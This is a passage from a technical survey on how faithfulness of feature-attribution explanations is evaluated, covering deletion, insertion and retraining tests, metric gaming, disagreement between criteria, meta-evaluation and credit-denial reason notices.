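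Their example is a network that classifies the sentiment of single words. The evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a special mask token, so every altered input is the same. The mask token never occurred in training, so the training data does little to determine the network's output for it, yet every comprehensiveness value is the output for the original word minus this output.

How unfamiliar the altered inputs are depends on how one removes a word. Hase and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, with ten random seeds each. They then removed random words in five ways and used the remaining accuracy as a sign of familiarity. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced words with the mask token or hid them from the network's attention mechanism. On sentences from film reviews, setting the word's internal vector to zero lowered BERT's accuracy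 by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did. Averaging over plausible substitute words from a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option. That last result may be weak evidence about familiarity, though, because a fluent substitute can change the meaning of the sentence, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on such inputs too. For each training example, they add a copy with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

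The extra training also changed the test results. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search for the best words to keep reached a sufficiency of −1.5 points in ordinary models, so the models were slightly more confident with a few words than with the full text. After the extra training, the best sufficiency the same search could reach was 15.4 points. Some of the ordinary models' excellent sufficiency therefore came from their odd responses to fragments.

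The developer has to apply this remedy before releasing the model. An auditor who applies it to a finished classifier ends up testing a different classifier from the one in service. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that the remedy entirely removes the influence of the random seed.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues test the scores on a newly trained model rather than the original. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes scores for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network still does well on the altered test images, the removed pixels can't have carried information that it needed.

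They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ResNet-50, a standard network. On the original images, the network reached 76.68% accuracy. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the images looked unlike those used in training.

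Surprisingly, gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random scores, and often did worse. Two other methods, one that averages the squares of noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. The test took a lot of computation, because Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total.

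More seriously, ROAR no longer tests the classifier that the scores describe. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 uses only one of two identical features, so the scores (1, 0) describe it perfectly. But once x_1 is removed, a retrained model uses x_2 and loses no accuracy, so ROAR rates these scores as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are removed. That drop would show that the features were useful together, but not which one the original model used.

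*GANMEX* (2020) says that the area over the perturbation curve evaluates a particular model, while ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues give an artificial example in which the two tests can give very different results. All 16 features contain the same strong noise, and only four also contain a weak signal about the label. They describe a ranking that puts the other 12 first as the worst possible. Removing those 12 without retraining quickly hurts accuracy, which they count as an error of the test. If the model is retrained, accuracy doesn't fall until the four informative features start to be removed.

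But the 12 features are suppressors, like x_2 in Wilming and colleagues' example. A linear model fitted to all 16 features will generally use them to cancel the shared noise. When it does, removing them damages the model, and scores that credit them describe it correctly. Both tests were therefore correct, the one without retraining about the model and ROAR about the data.

### Clues left behind by the removal

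Retraining brings a further problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Li and colleagues blanked out 70% of the pixels in small photographs in two ways. Both removed the centre, where the object usually is, but the second also blanked a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. The network retrained on the first set of images reached an accuracy of 0.66. The network retrained on the second set reached 0.88, because it had learned to identify the class from the position of the small blank area.

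Attribution methods can leave such clues unintentionally. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the network must detect whether an object is on the left or the right. A good method highlights the object. After the object is removed, a retrained network can still get every answer correct from the position of the hole, so the test rates the method poorly.

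Their analysis uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let x′ be the altered image, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and Y the class. Then

I(x′; Y) = I(x′; Y | M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once we know the mask. The second term is what the mask's shape reveals by itself. The third corrects for the second, but if the mask can be read off the altered image, as when the removed pixels are blacked out, the third term is zero and the shape contributes in full.

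This helps explain why results depend on the order of removal. A clue in the mask makes a method look worse when the evaluator removes the most relevant pixels first, because low accuracy then counts as good. The same clue makes the method look better when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because high accuracy then counts as good. Rong and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and two of its variants ranked differently depending on the order.

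Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to see by filling each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise. They found that retraining then made little difference, and skipping it saved up to 99% of the computation. Without retraining, the test again evaluates the original classifier. However, the removal is less thorough, because a blend of neighbouring pixels preserves much of what a small removed patch showed. The method also requires neighbouring features to resemble each other, so it suits pixels but not the columns of a loan application.

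Neither ROAR nor ROAD is safe from a simpler trick. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, took finished heatmaps and blurred them. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, because the blur filter has no access to it. If the tests measured only how much a heatmap reveals about the classifier, blurring should not help. But in 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal, it usually did:

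| Test | Improved by a Gaussian blur | Improved by spreading local maxima |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small, but their direction is hard to dismiss. Song and colleagues trace them to the shape of the removed regions. They removed half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, without using a classifier to choose which half. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. A large rectangle often covers the bird, while scattered holes leave it recognisable. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so shape may also explain part of those methods' advantage.

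Song and colleagues also give a proof with two coins, where the label copies the first coin. A fixed map that always ranks the first coin highest gets a perfect ROAR result for every classifier, including one that uses only the second coin. This happens because, once the first coin is removed, the second carries no information about the label.

Robust-fidelity methods from 2024 and 2025 limit how much each test removes by taking out a random part of the top-ranked features instead of all of them. This keeps the altered inputs closer to real ones. The later version also fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked inputs. The same fine-tuned model can test every attribution method, which takes far less compute than ROAR, and because it is trained on random masks, it can't learn clues from any particular method's masks. But it still differs slightly from the deployed model. Removing only part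 of the features also makes redundancy harder to detect, since a copy of the evidence is more likely to survive.

### When the test becomes the target

Anyone who believes that insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness should want the scores that do best on them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, a method that aims to produce those scores. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, which takes the classifier's internal representations as input and gives every pixel a score.

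In training, the program chooses six random values of n for each image. For each value, it keeps the n highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the complete image. A ranking has no useful gradient, because tiny changes to the scores usually leave the order unchanged. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise before ranking and compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the cut-off between kept and replaced pixels.

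They trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the insertion area with blurred replacements minus the deletion area with zeros. They compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
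| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

RISE scores pixels by covering the image with many random masks. NEMt is an earlier method from the same family as Ra-NEM. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came only fifth, even though it was trained for this kind of test. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because it predicts the scores for a new image in one pass, while most of the other methods work on each image directly. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over the four classifiers. The runner-up worked on only three of them, where it averaged 0.455 and Ra-NEM averaged 0.490.

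The replacement value mattered a great deal. For ConvNeXt, Møller and colleagues also computed both areas with the same replacement. The last column below gives the main result, with its mixture of zeros and blur:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur | Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

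Switching from zeros to blur cuts Ra-NEM's score by 44% and its lead over RISE from 0.199 to 0.063. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods appears stable. That is true of the first three columns, but in the last one Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, the comparison between Integrated Gradients and RISE depends on the choice of zeros or blur, which is unrelated to either method.

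Optimising one curve does not necessarily optimise the other. Møller and colleagues derive that the two areas are equivalent when both curves use the same replacement, but their formula for deletion removes the least relevant features first, which contradicts both the usual definition and their own description. Under the usual definition, the classifier that needs only "superb" or "moving" is a counterexample. The rankings "superb, moving, film, this" and "superb, film, moving, this" both have an insertion area of 0.9, but their deletion areas are 0.6 and 0.7.

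A single ranking may also fail to give the best n features for every n. Suppose "classic" alone gives a probability of 0.7, "not" and "bad" together give 0.9, and each of those two alone gives 0.5. The best single word is "classic", but the best pair doesn't include it. Møller and colleagues prove that their ranking yields the best set of every size if these sets are nested, but they concede that this assumption is unrealistic for many models.

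If the curves define faithfulness, Ra-NEM is more faithful than its rivals on three of the four classifiers, just as the gradient is best by Potyka and colleagues' condition and a least-squares fit is best by infidelity. If the curves are only evidence of faithfulness, some of Ra-NEM's lead may come from pixels that happen to push the classifier towards high confidence on unnatural images. When Møller and colleagues scrambled the classifier's weights, the new heatmaps had an average rank correlation of only 0.05 with the old ones, so Ra-NEM doesn't merely outline objects regardless of the classifier. This doesn't rule out that it exploits the classifier's quirks, because scrambling the weights changes those too. Møller and colleagues also note that only the order of Ra-NEM's scores is meaningful, so a score of 4 doesn't mean twice the influence of a score of 2.

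Hsia and colleagues had shown earlier that changing the classifier can inflate scores on such tests, even when the highlighted words stay the same and the explanations are no better. They added a detector, a trained language model that identifies whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or is missing them. For complete texts, the modified classifier returns the original classifier's output. For the highlighted words alone, it reports a probability of 1 for the predicted class, and for texts without them, it reports 0.

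If the classifier's probability for the complete text is c, comprehensiveness is at most c and sufficiency (in their convention, where higher is better) is at most 1 − c. The two can therefore add up to at most 1. The trick came close to this limit. On film reviews, where accuracy on complete texts stayed exactly the same, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Highlighted words chosen by | Original classifier | With the detector |
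|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words in the manipulated classifier thus scored higher than LIME's words in the original one. The scores are correct in a narrow sense, since removing the highlighted words does make the manipulated classifier's confidence drop sharply, but this happens only on mutilated texts that no user would submit. A company that supplies both the classifier and the scores could use this manipulation to pass an audit. To detect it, the auditor would have to inspect the program itself or test it with ordinary rewritten texts.

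Using a separate model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X trains an evaluator on randomly masked texts and tests whether it can recover the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues found that a method can score optimally by encoding the label in its choice of which words to highlight, much like the selectors that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

### Language models and the number of words kept

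For language models, attribution methods can score the words of a prompt by their influence on the next token. Some recent tests for these models don't cut the ranking at a fixed n. They treat each score s_i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping word i. A word that isn't kept has its internal vector set to zero. The test then measures how far the distribution over next tokens has moved, using the Hellinger distance between the old probabilities p_j and the new ones q_j:

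H = (1/√2) · √( Σ_j (√p_j − √q_j)² )

Let H_0 be the distance when every word is zeroed. *Soft sufficiency* is max(0, H_0 − H) / H_0, so it is 1 if the kept words leave the output unchanged. *Soft comprehensiveness* instead keeps each word with probability 1 − s_i, so high-scoring words tend to disappear, and divides the resulting distance by H_0.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this rewards methods with high scores overall. The expected number of words kept is simply the sum of the scores. For film reviews and a version of Llama, an open-weight language model, with 8 billion parameters, they found:

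| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second to Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, because the random scores kept ten times as many words as Value Zeroing, which zeroes one word at a time and measures the effect.

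Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text, so that the average of the new scores equals a target π. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and another gives each word 0.5. The first keeps 1.4 words on average and the second keeps 2. With α = 2, the scores become (0.64, 0.36, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Both methods now keep one word on average, but only the first keeps some words more often than others. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the curve.

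After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on all three language models tested. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores averaged 0.510 over five datasets, while the other methods were between 0.590 and 0.619. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring because, although Grad-ELLM was best with 0.420, random scores, with 0.377, beat Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when the target is above about one half. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs many words for context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

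Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness deserves some caution. On one of the two smaller models, its average was 0.919, ahead of DeepLIFT's 0.887. Most of that average comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40. Values above 1 are possible because removing the high-scoring words can change the output more than removing every word does. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.550, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose how many of the language model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, based on the same measures they then report.

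The correction equalises how many words the methods keep, but not how unusual the altered prompts are. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a prompt with half its words replaced by zero vectors is still unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, but this is hardly an option for someone who only wants to audit a finished language model.

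## Why criteria disagree, and how to choose one for a purpose

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rate a different set of scores as the most faithful, even when the evaluator knows exactly how the model responds. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has only four features.

### One prediction, three winners

Each feature is either present or absent, and the model gives these outputs:

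| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

Dividing the outputs by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any of the rankings below. The output never falls when a feature is added, so the example doesn't depend on a non-monotonic model.

We can compare three sets of scores for the input with all four features: A = (12, 3, 2, 1), B = (2, 4, 3, 1) and C = (2, 1, 4, 3). Here we compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, which lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A's scores equal these drops, so its mean squared error is 0. B's scores differ from the drops by −10, 1, 1 and 0, so its mean squared error is 102/4 = 25.5. C's differ by −10, −2, 2 and 2, which gives 112/4 = 28.

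Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on the two highest-scoring features. For B these are features 2 and 3. Keeping only those two leaves an output of 7, so B's sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4 and an output of 5, so its comprehensiveness is 15. The same steps for A and C complete the table:

| Scores | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
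|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each set of scores wins once. A is perfect by infidelity and last on both of the other criteria.

The criteria disagree about the winner because the features interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. A test that removes one feature at a time can't detect this. If each feature added a fixed amount to the output, scores equal to those amounts would be best by all three criteria, because the two features with the largest amounts would be the best pair both to keep and to remove. The criteria could still disagree about imperfect scores, because infidelity depends on the size of every score, while the other two depend only on which features score highest.

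### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe every such criterion by three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The *assessment* decides what response counts in the scores' favour at each altered input. The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e at the input x is

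Faith(e; x) = 𝒜_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω) ]

where ν is the distribution from which the comparisons ω come, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Six of them are:

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs altered by a chosen distribution of changes | Minus the squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
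| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | Drop in output, paired with the sum of the removed features' scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Drop in output | None needed (one comparison) |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top 0, 1, 2, … features removed | Drop in output | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to the top features | Size of the change, up or down | Mean |
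| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | Minus the drop in output | None needed (one comparison) |

Criteria that look alike can give different results for the same ranking. Because the prediction gap counts rises in the output as well as falls, a word that is evidence against the predicted class can improve a ranking's result on this measure but worsen it on comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve.

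The criteria also use the scores at different points. Infidelity tests all explanations on the same altered inputs and uses the scores to predict how the classifier's output will change. In comprehensiveness, the scores determine which features the evaluator removes, so different explanations are tested on different inputs. If the classifier responds strangely to one of these inputs, only the explanation that led to it is rated better or worse as a result.

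The scheme covers only criteria that run a fixed model on altered inputs, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains a new model. The division into parts is also not unique, because one can sometimes move a step of the calculation from the assessment to the aggregation without changing the result.

### An incomplete requirement, rival concepts or noisy measurements

Criteria might disagree for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different response. They might be imperfect measurements of the same quantity. They might express rival concepts of faithfulness, much as people hold rival concepts of fairness. Or they might fill in one incomplete requirement in different ways, which is the view Shanklin and colleagues defend.

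Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in the four-feature example because they are different quantities. The example involves no sampling or estimation, so better procedures and larger samples can't bring them together. Other disagreements may well be measurement problems, such as those between two ways of approximating an agreed distribution of inputs. Shanklin and colleagues accept this, and they leave open whether disagreements caused by the choice of replacement values are measurement problems or differences in the quantity being measured.

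They argue that all eight criteria share one standard of accuracy rather than expressing rival concepts. Each criterion attributes a claim to the explanation and checks that claim against the model's outputs. This argument is partly circular, because their scheme admits only criteria that work from outputs. It excludes from the start any criterion that requires faithful scores to follow the steps inside the network, even though such a criterion rests on a different concept of faithfulness. No choice of comparisons would settle a dispute over, for example, Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, which holds that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.

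Their other argument doesn't rely on the scheme and is more convincing. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and attribution scores alone don't specify one. A list that contains features 2 and 3 may mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. The numbers (2, 4, 3, 1) may be predictions of how far the output will drop, or merely a ranking. Requiring accuracy doesn't settle which claim is meant, so we have to choose one based on how the explanation will be used.

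In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) describe sufficiency as a test for false negatives (important features missing from the explanation) and comprehensiveness as a test for false positives (unimportant features included in it). They suggest that a loan applicant needs an explanation without false positives, so that acting on the listed features changes the output. Someone vetting a risk model for a hospital or a court may prefer a more complete explanation and accept that it takes longer to read.

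These labels are useful but overstate what both tests detect. For the review in which either "superb" or "moving" was enough, a list with only "superb" has perfect sufficiency even though it omits "moving". A list with one decisive feature and one irrelevant feature has the same comprehensiveness as a list with only the decisive feature, so the test doesn't detect the false positive.

On this view, averaging several criteria makes little sense. In the four-feature example, B has the best average rank, with one first place and two second places, but "best on average" isn't a claim about the model that anyone could check or use.

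In practice, the first step is to find out which kind of disagreement is present. Sarpong and Commey propose an order of checks for attribution methods that disagree. One first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same units as features, then compares their baselines and how they fill in missing features, and measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. The disagreement is substantive only if all of this matches. The same order works for criteria.

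### Testing the criteria themselves

A criterion may be right in principle and still give unreliable results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using statistics from psychological testing. They treated each attribution method as a test, each image as a rater and the faithfulness criterion as the marking scheme, then checked whether the same methods scored best on different images.

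The study used one network, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy, and all 10,000 test images. It compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. The criteria were the area over the perturbation curve, with either the most or the least relevant pixels removed first, and the correlation between pixels' scores and the effect of changing each pixel alone. The replacement pixels were either the average colour or random colours.

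Agreement between images was measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for removing the 100 most relevant pixels and filling them with the average colour. With random colours, the same test reached 0.22. The edge detector's rank was more consistent across images than the ranks of the real methods. Without it, the highest alpha was 0.37, and alpha for the single-pixel correlation fell as low as 0.04.

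A low alpha may come from a noisy criterion, or one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships, in which case the rankings should differ. Either way, a method's average over a dataset is a poor guide to whether its scores are faithful for the next image, which matters wherever each decision affects a different person.

Removing the least relevant pixels first produced a worse result. It roughly reversed the ranking of methods obtained by removing the most relevant pixels first. The edge detector and one other method did best, although an edge detector can't be faithful to a network it never uses. The detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

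Tomsett and colleagues also computed correlations between criteria across images. For SHAP, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave values with a correlation of 0.77. A high value is good in the first test and bad in the second, so unless they reversed the sign of one measure, which they don't mention, SHAP tended to do well by one test on the images where it did badly by the other. Perhaps the network's confidence collapses easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. The single-pixel correlation was only weakly related to removing the most relevant pixels first, with values from 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the method.

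They stress that testing one network can show only that these criteria can be unreliable, not that they are unreliable in general. A later paper, *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), keeps the alpha statistic and proposes changes to how the classifier is trained. This may help researchers who build benchmarks, but an auditor has to assess the classifier as already trained.

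Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began by comparing four explanations for a sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation was the best by one criterion and the worst by sufficiency. To find out which criteria deserve more trust, they tested how often each one rates a real explanation above random scores. They call this frequency *diagnosticity*.

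For each of three text datasets and two classifiers, they drew 8,000 pairs. One member of each pair came from LIME, from omitting words one at a time, or from a version of the gradient or Integrated Gradients. The other gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. The classifiers were BERT and a smaller convolutional network. These are the averages over the three datasets, with the number of times the evaluator has to run the classifier for each text:

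| Criterion | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of removing single words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Smallest share of top words whose removal changes the class | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
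| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last row is low because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so most pairs end in a tie, which counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need little computation.

Tossing a coin would score 50%, and even comprehensiveness ranked the random scores above the real explanation about a quarter of the time. Some of those rankings may be correct, because about a third of the real explanations used the length of the gradient or of the integrated gradient, which ignores whether a word counts for or against the class, and a lucky random ranking could be more faithful. To allow for such cases, Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by less than ε if the real explanation is the more faithful one with a probability above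 1 − ε, but they don't measure ε. The test also favours criteria that resemble the methods in the pairs, because scores computed by omitting words will do well when the evaluator removes words. A criterion that reliably ranks real explanations above random scores may still be unable to separate two good methods, which is the comparison people usually need.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) tested criteria on tabular data by deliberately spoiling explanations. For a logistic regression on synthetic data, they took each feature's value times its weight as the true explanation. They then shuffled a growing share of the explanations between rows, so that more of them belonged to the wrong input. A good criterion should give steadily worse scores as that share rises from 0 to 1.

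Of the three criteria they tried, only the area under an ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as features are perturbed in order of importance, behaved this way. The prediction gap on important features went up and down. The third criterion, a geometric measure of how similar each method's explanations are to those of the other methods, barely changed until half the rows were wrong. It measures agreement between methods rather than faithfulness, and as Barr and colleagues point out, it will tend to pick a poor method if most of the candidates are poor.

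The prediction gap may have failed because it measures local sensitivity, while the "true" explanation measures contribution. In a logistic regression, the noise that the prediction gap adds to a continuous feature changes the logit by the noise times the weight, whatever the feature's value. Ranking features by weight therefore scores well, but the "true" explanation ranked them by weight times value. Moving that ranking to another row doesn't necessarily make it a worse ranking by weight. If this mismatch caused the failure, more samples wouldn't fix it.

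Barr and colleagues then compared the criteria on five datasets, with three attribution methods and four baselines for each, and found little agreement between the rankings. The settings also affected the rankings. On a dataset of spam emails, they used the prediction gap to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients. A baseline of examples from the opposite class ranked first when they perturbed up to 11 features, a sample of the training data ranked first for 12 to 41, and the median of each feature ranked first for more than 41. With one kind of noise, random scores ranked above the median baseline.

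In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turn such checks into MetaQuantus, a general framework for identifying reliable criteria. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025) studied fidelity metrics and concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" (quoted by Shanklin and colleagues).

Tests like these can rule out a criterion. For example, the edge detector's success should rule out the criterion that removes the least relevant pixels first and fills them with an average colour. But when two criteria both work, the tests can't show which to use. Someone who needs to know what would happen if a feature changed can't learn that from a measure of sufficiency, even a perfectly reliable one.

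### Choosing a criterion for credit-denial notices

The notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants show how far a setting can narrow the choice. The duty to state principal reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the rule and its official interpretation in June 2026, the interpretation contains these points:

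- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".
- If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the notice may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- The lender may choose its own method of selecting reasons. One example compares the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, and another uses the average of all applicants.

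Two changes to the surrounding law have not affected the duty to give reasons or the interpretation above. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, withdrew its 2022 guidance that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. A final rule of April 2026 removed the effects test from Regulation B. That test concerns policies that look neutral but have discriminatory results.

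These requirements exclude several options. Conditional SHAP scores can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, as they did with body mass index in the mortality model, so a lender who used them could name a factor that the system didn't score. ROAR describes a newly trained model rather than the one that denied the loan. Infidelity is stricter than the notice requires, because it tests the size of every score and the notice contains only a short list without sizes.

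Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo made the proposal mentioned at the beginning, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's log-odds of default and those of an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide this difference among the factors. The notice names the k factors with the largest shares.

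Shanklin and colleagues work out which criterion this procedure implicitly maximises. Let N be the set of k factors in the notice and D a random group of factors that the evaluator resets to their reference values. The implied faithfulness of the notice is the correlation

Corr_D ( s(x) − s(x∖D), |N ∩ D| / k )

between the fall in log-odds and the share of the named factors that are in the group. With m factors in total, groups of size t come up with a probability proportional to 1/(t(m − t)). For four factors, that means 4/11 for groups of one, 3/11 for groups of two and 4/11 for groups of three. They prove that this correlation ranks notices of the same length exactly as the average Shapley value of the named factors does. The procedure therefore treats "principal reasons" as the factors with the largest shares of the total difference. Whether a notice should make that claim depends on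 the reference profile and on how the procedure handles interactions.

Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a very favourable reference profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. The choice of reference profile can change which reason comes first. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and fall by 0.2 for each year since the applicant opened their oldest account. The applicant has a utilisation of 60%, and their oldest account is 4 years old.

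| Reference | Utilisation | Account age | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved | 40% | 5 years | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Very favourable | 30% | 15 years | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The applicant's problem is utilisation when we compare them with someone who barely qualified, but account age when we compare them with an excellent applicant, even though people with accounts only a year older than theirs get loans.

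Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line for three reasons. The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with an approval. The first example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. One purpose of the notice is to teach applicants where they fell short, and comparing them with someone far above the line does this badly.

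The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully determine which reference to use. The interpretation's other example uses the average of all applicants, so the law doesn't require a reference near the line. Many profiles also lie on the line. One applicant may barely qualify with a high income and large debts, and another with a low income and no debts, and comparisons with the two would give different reasons. Averaging over everyone near the line avoids an arbitrary choice but may produce a profile that no real applicant has.

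The second choice, how to treat interactions, is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A delinquency (a missed payment) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so the four factors get 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. A notice that gives the two highest-scoring factors as reasons therefore names the delinquency and the inquiries.

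But correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Other criteria choose other notices. The table gives the results for three possible pairs:

| Factors in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of the effects of correcting each alone | Effect of correcting both together | Excess log-odds if only these two are adverse |
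|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 5 | 7 | **7** | 3 |
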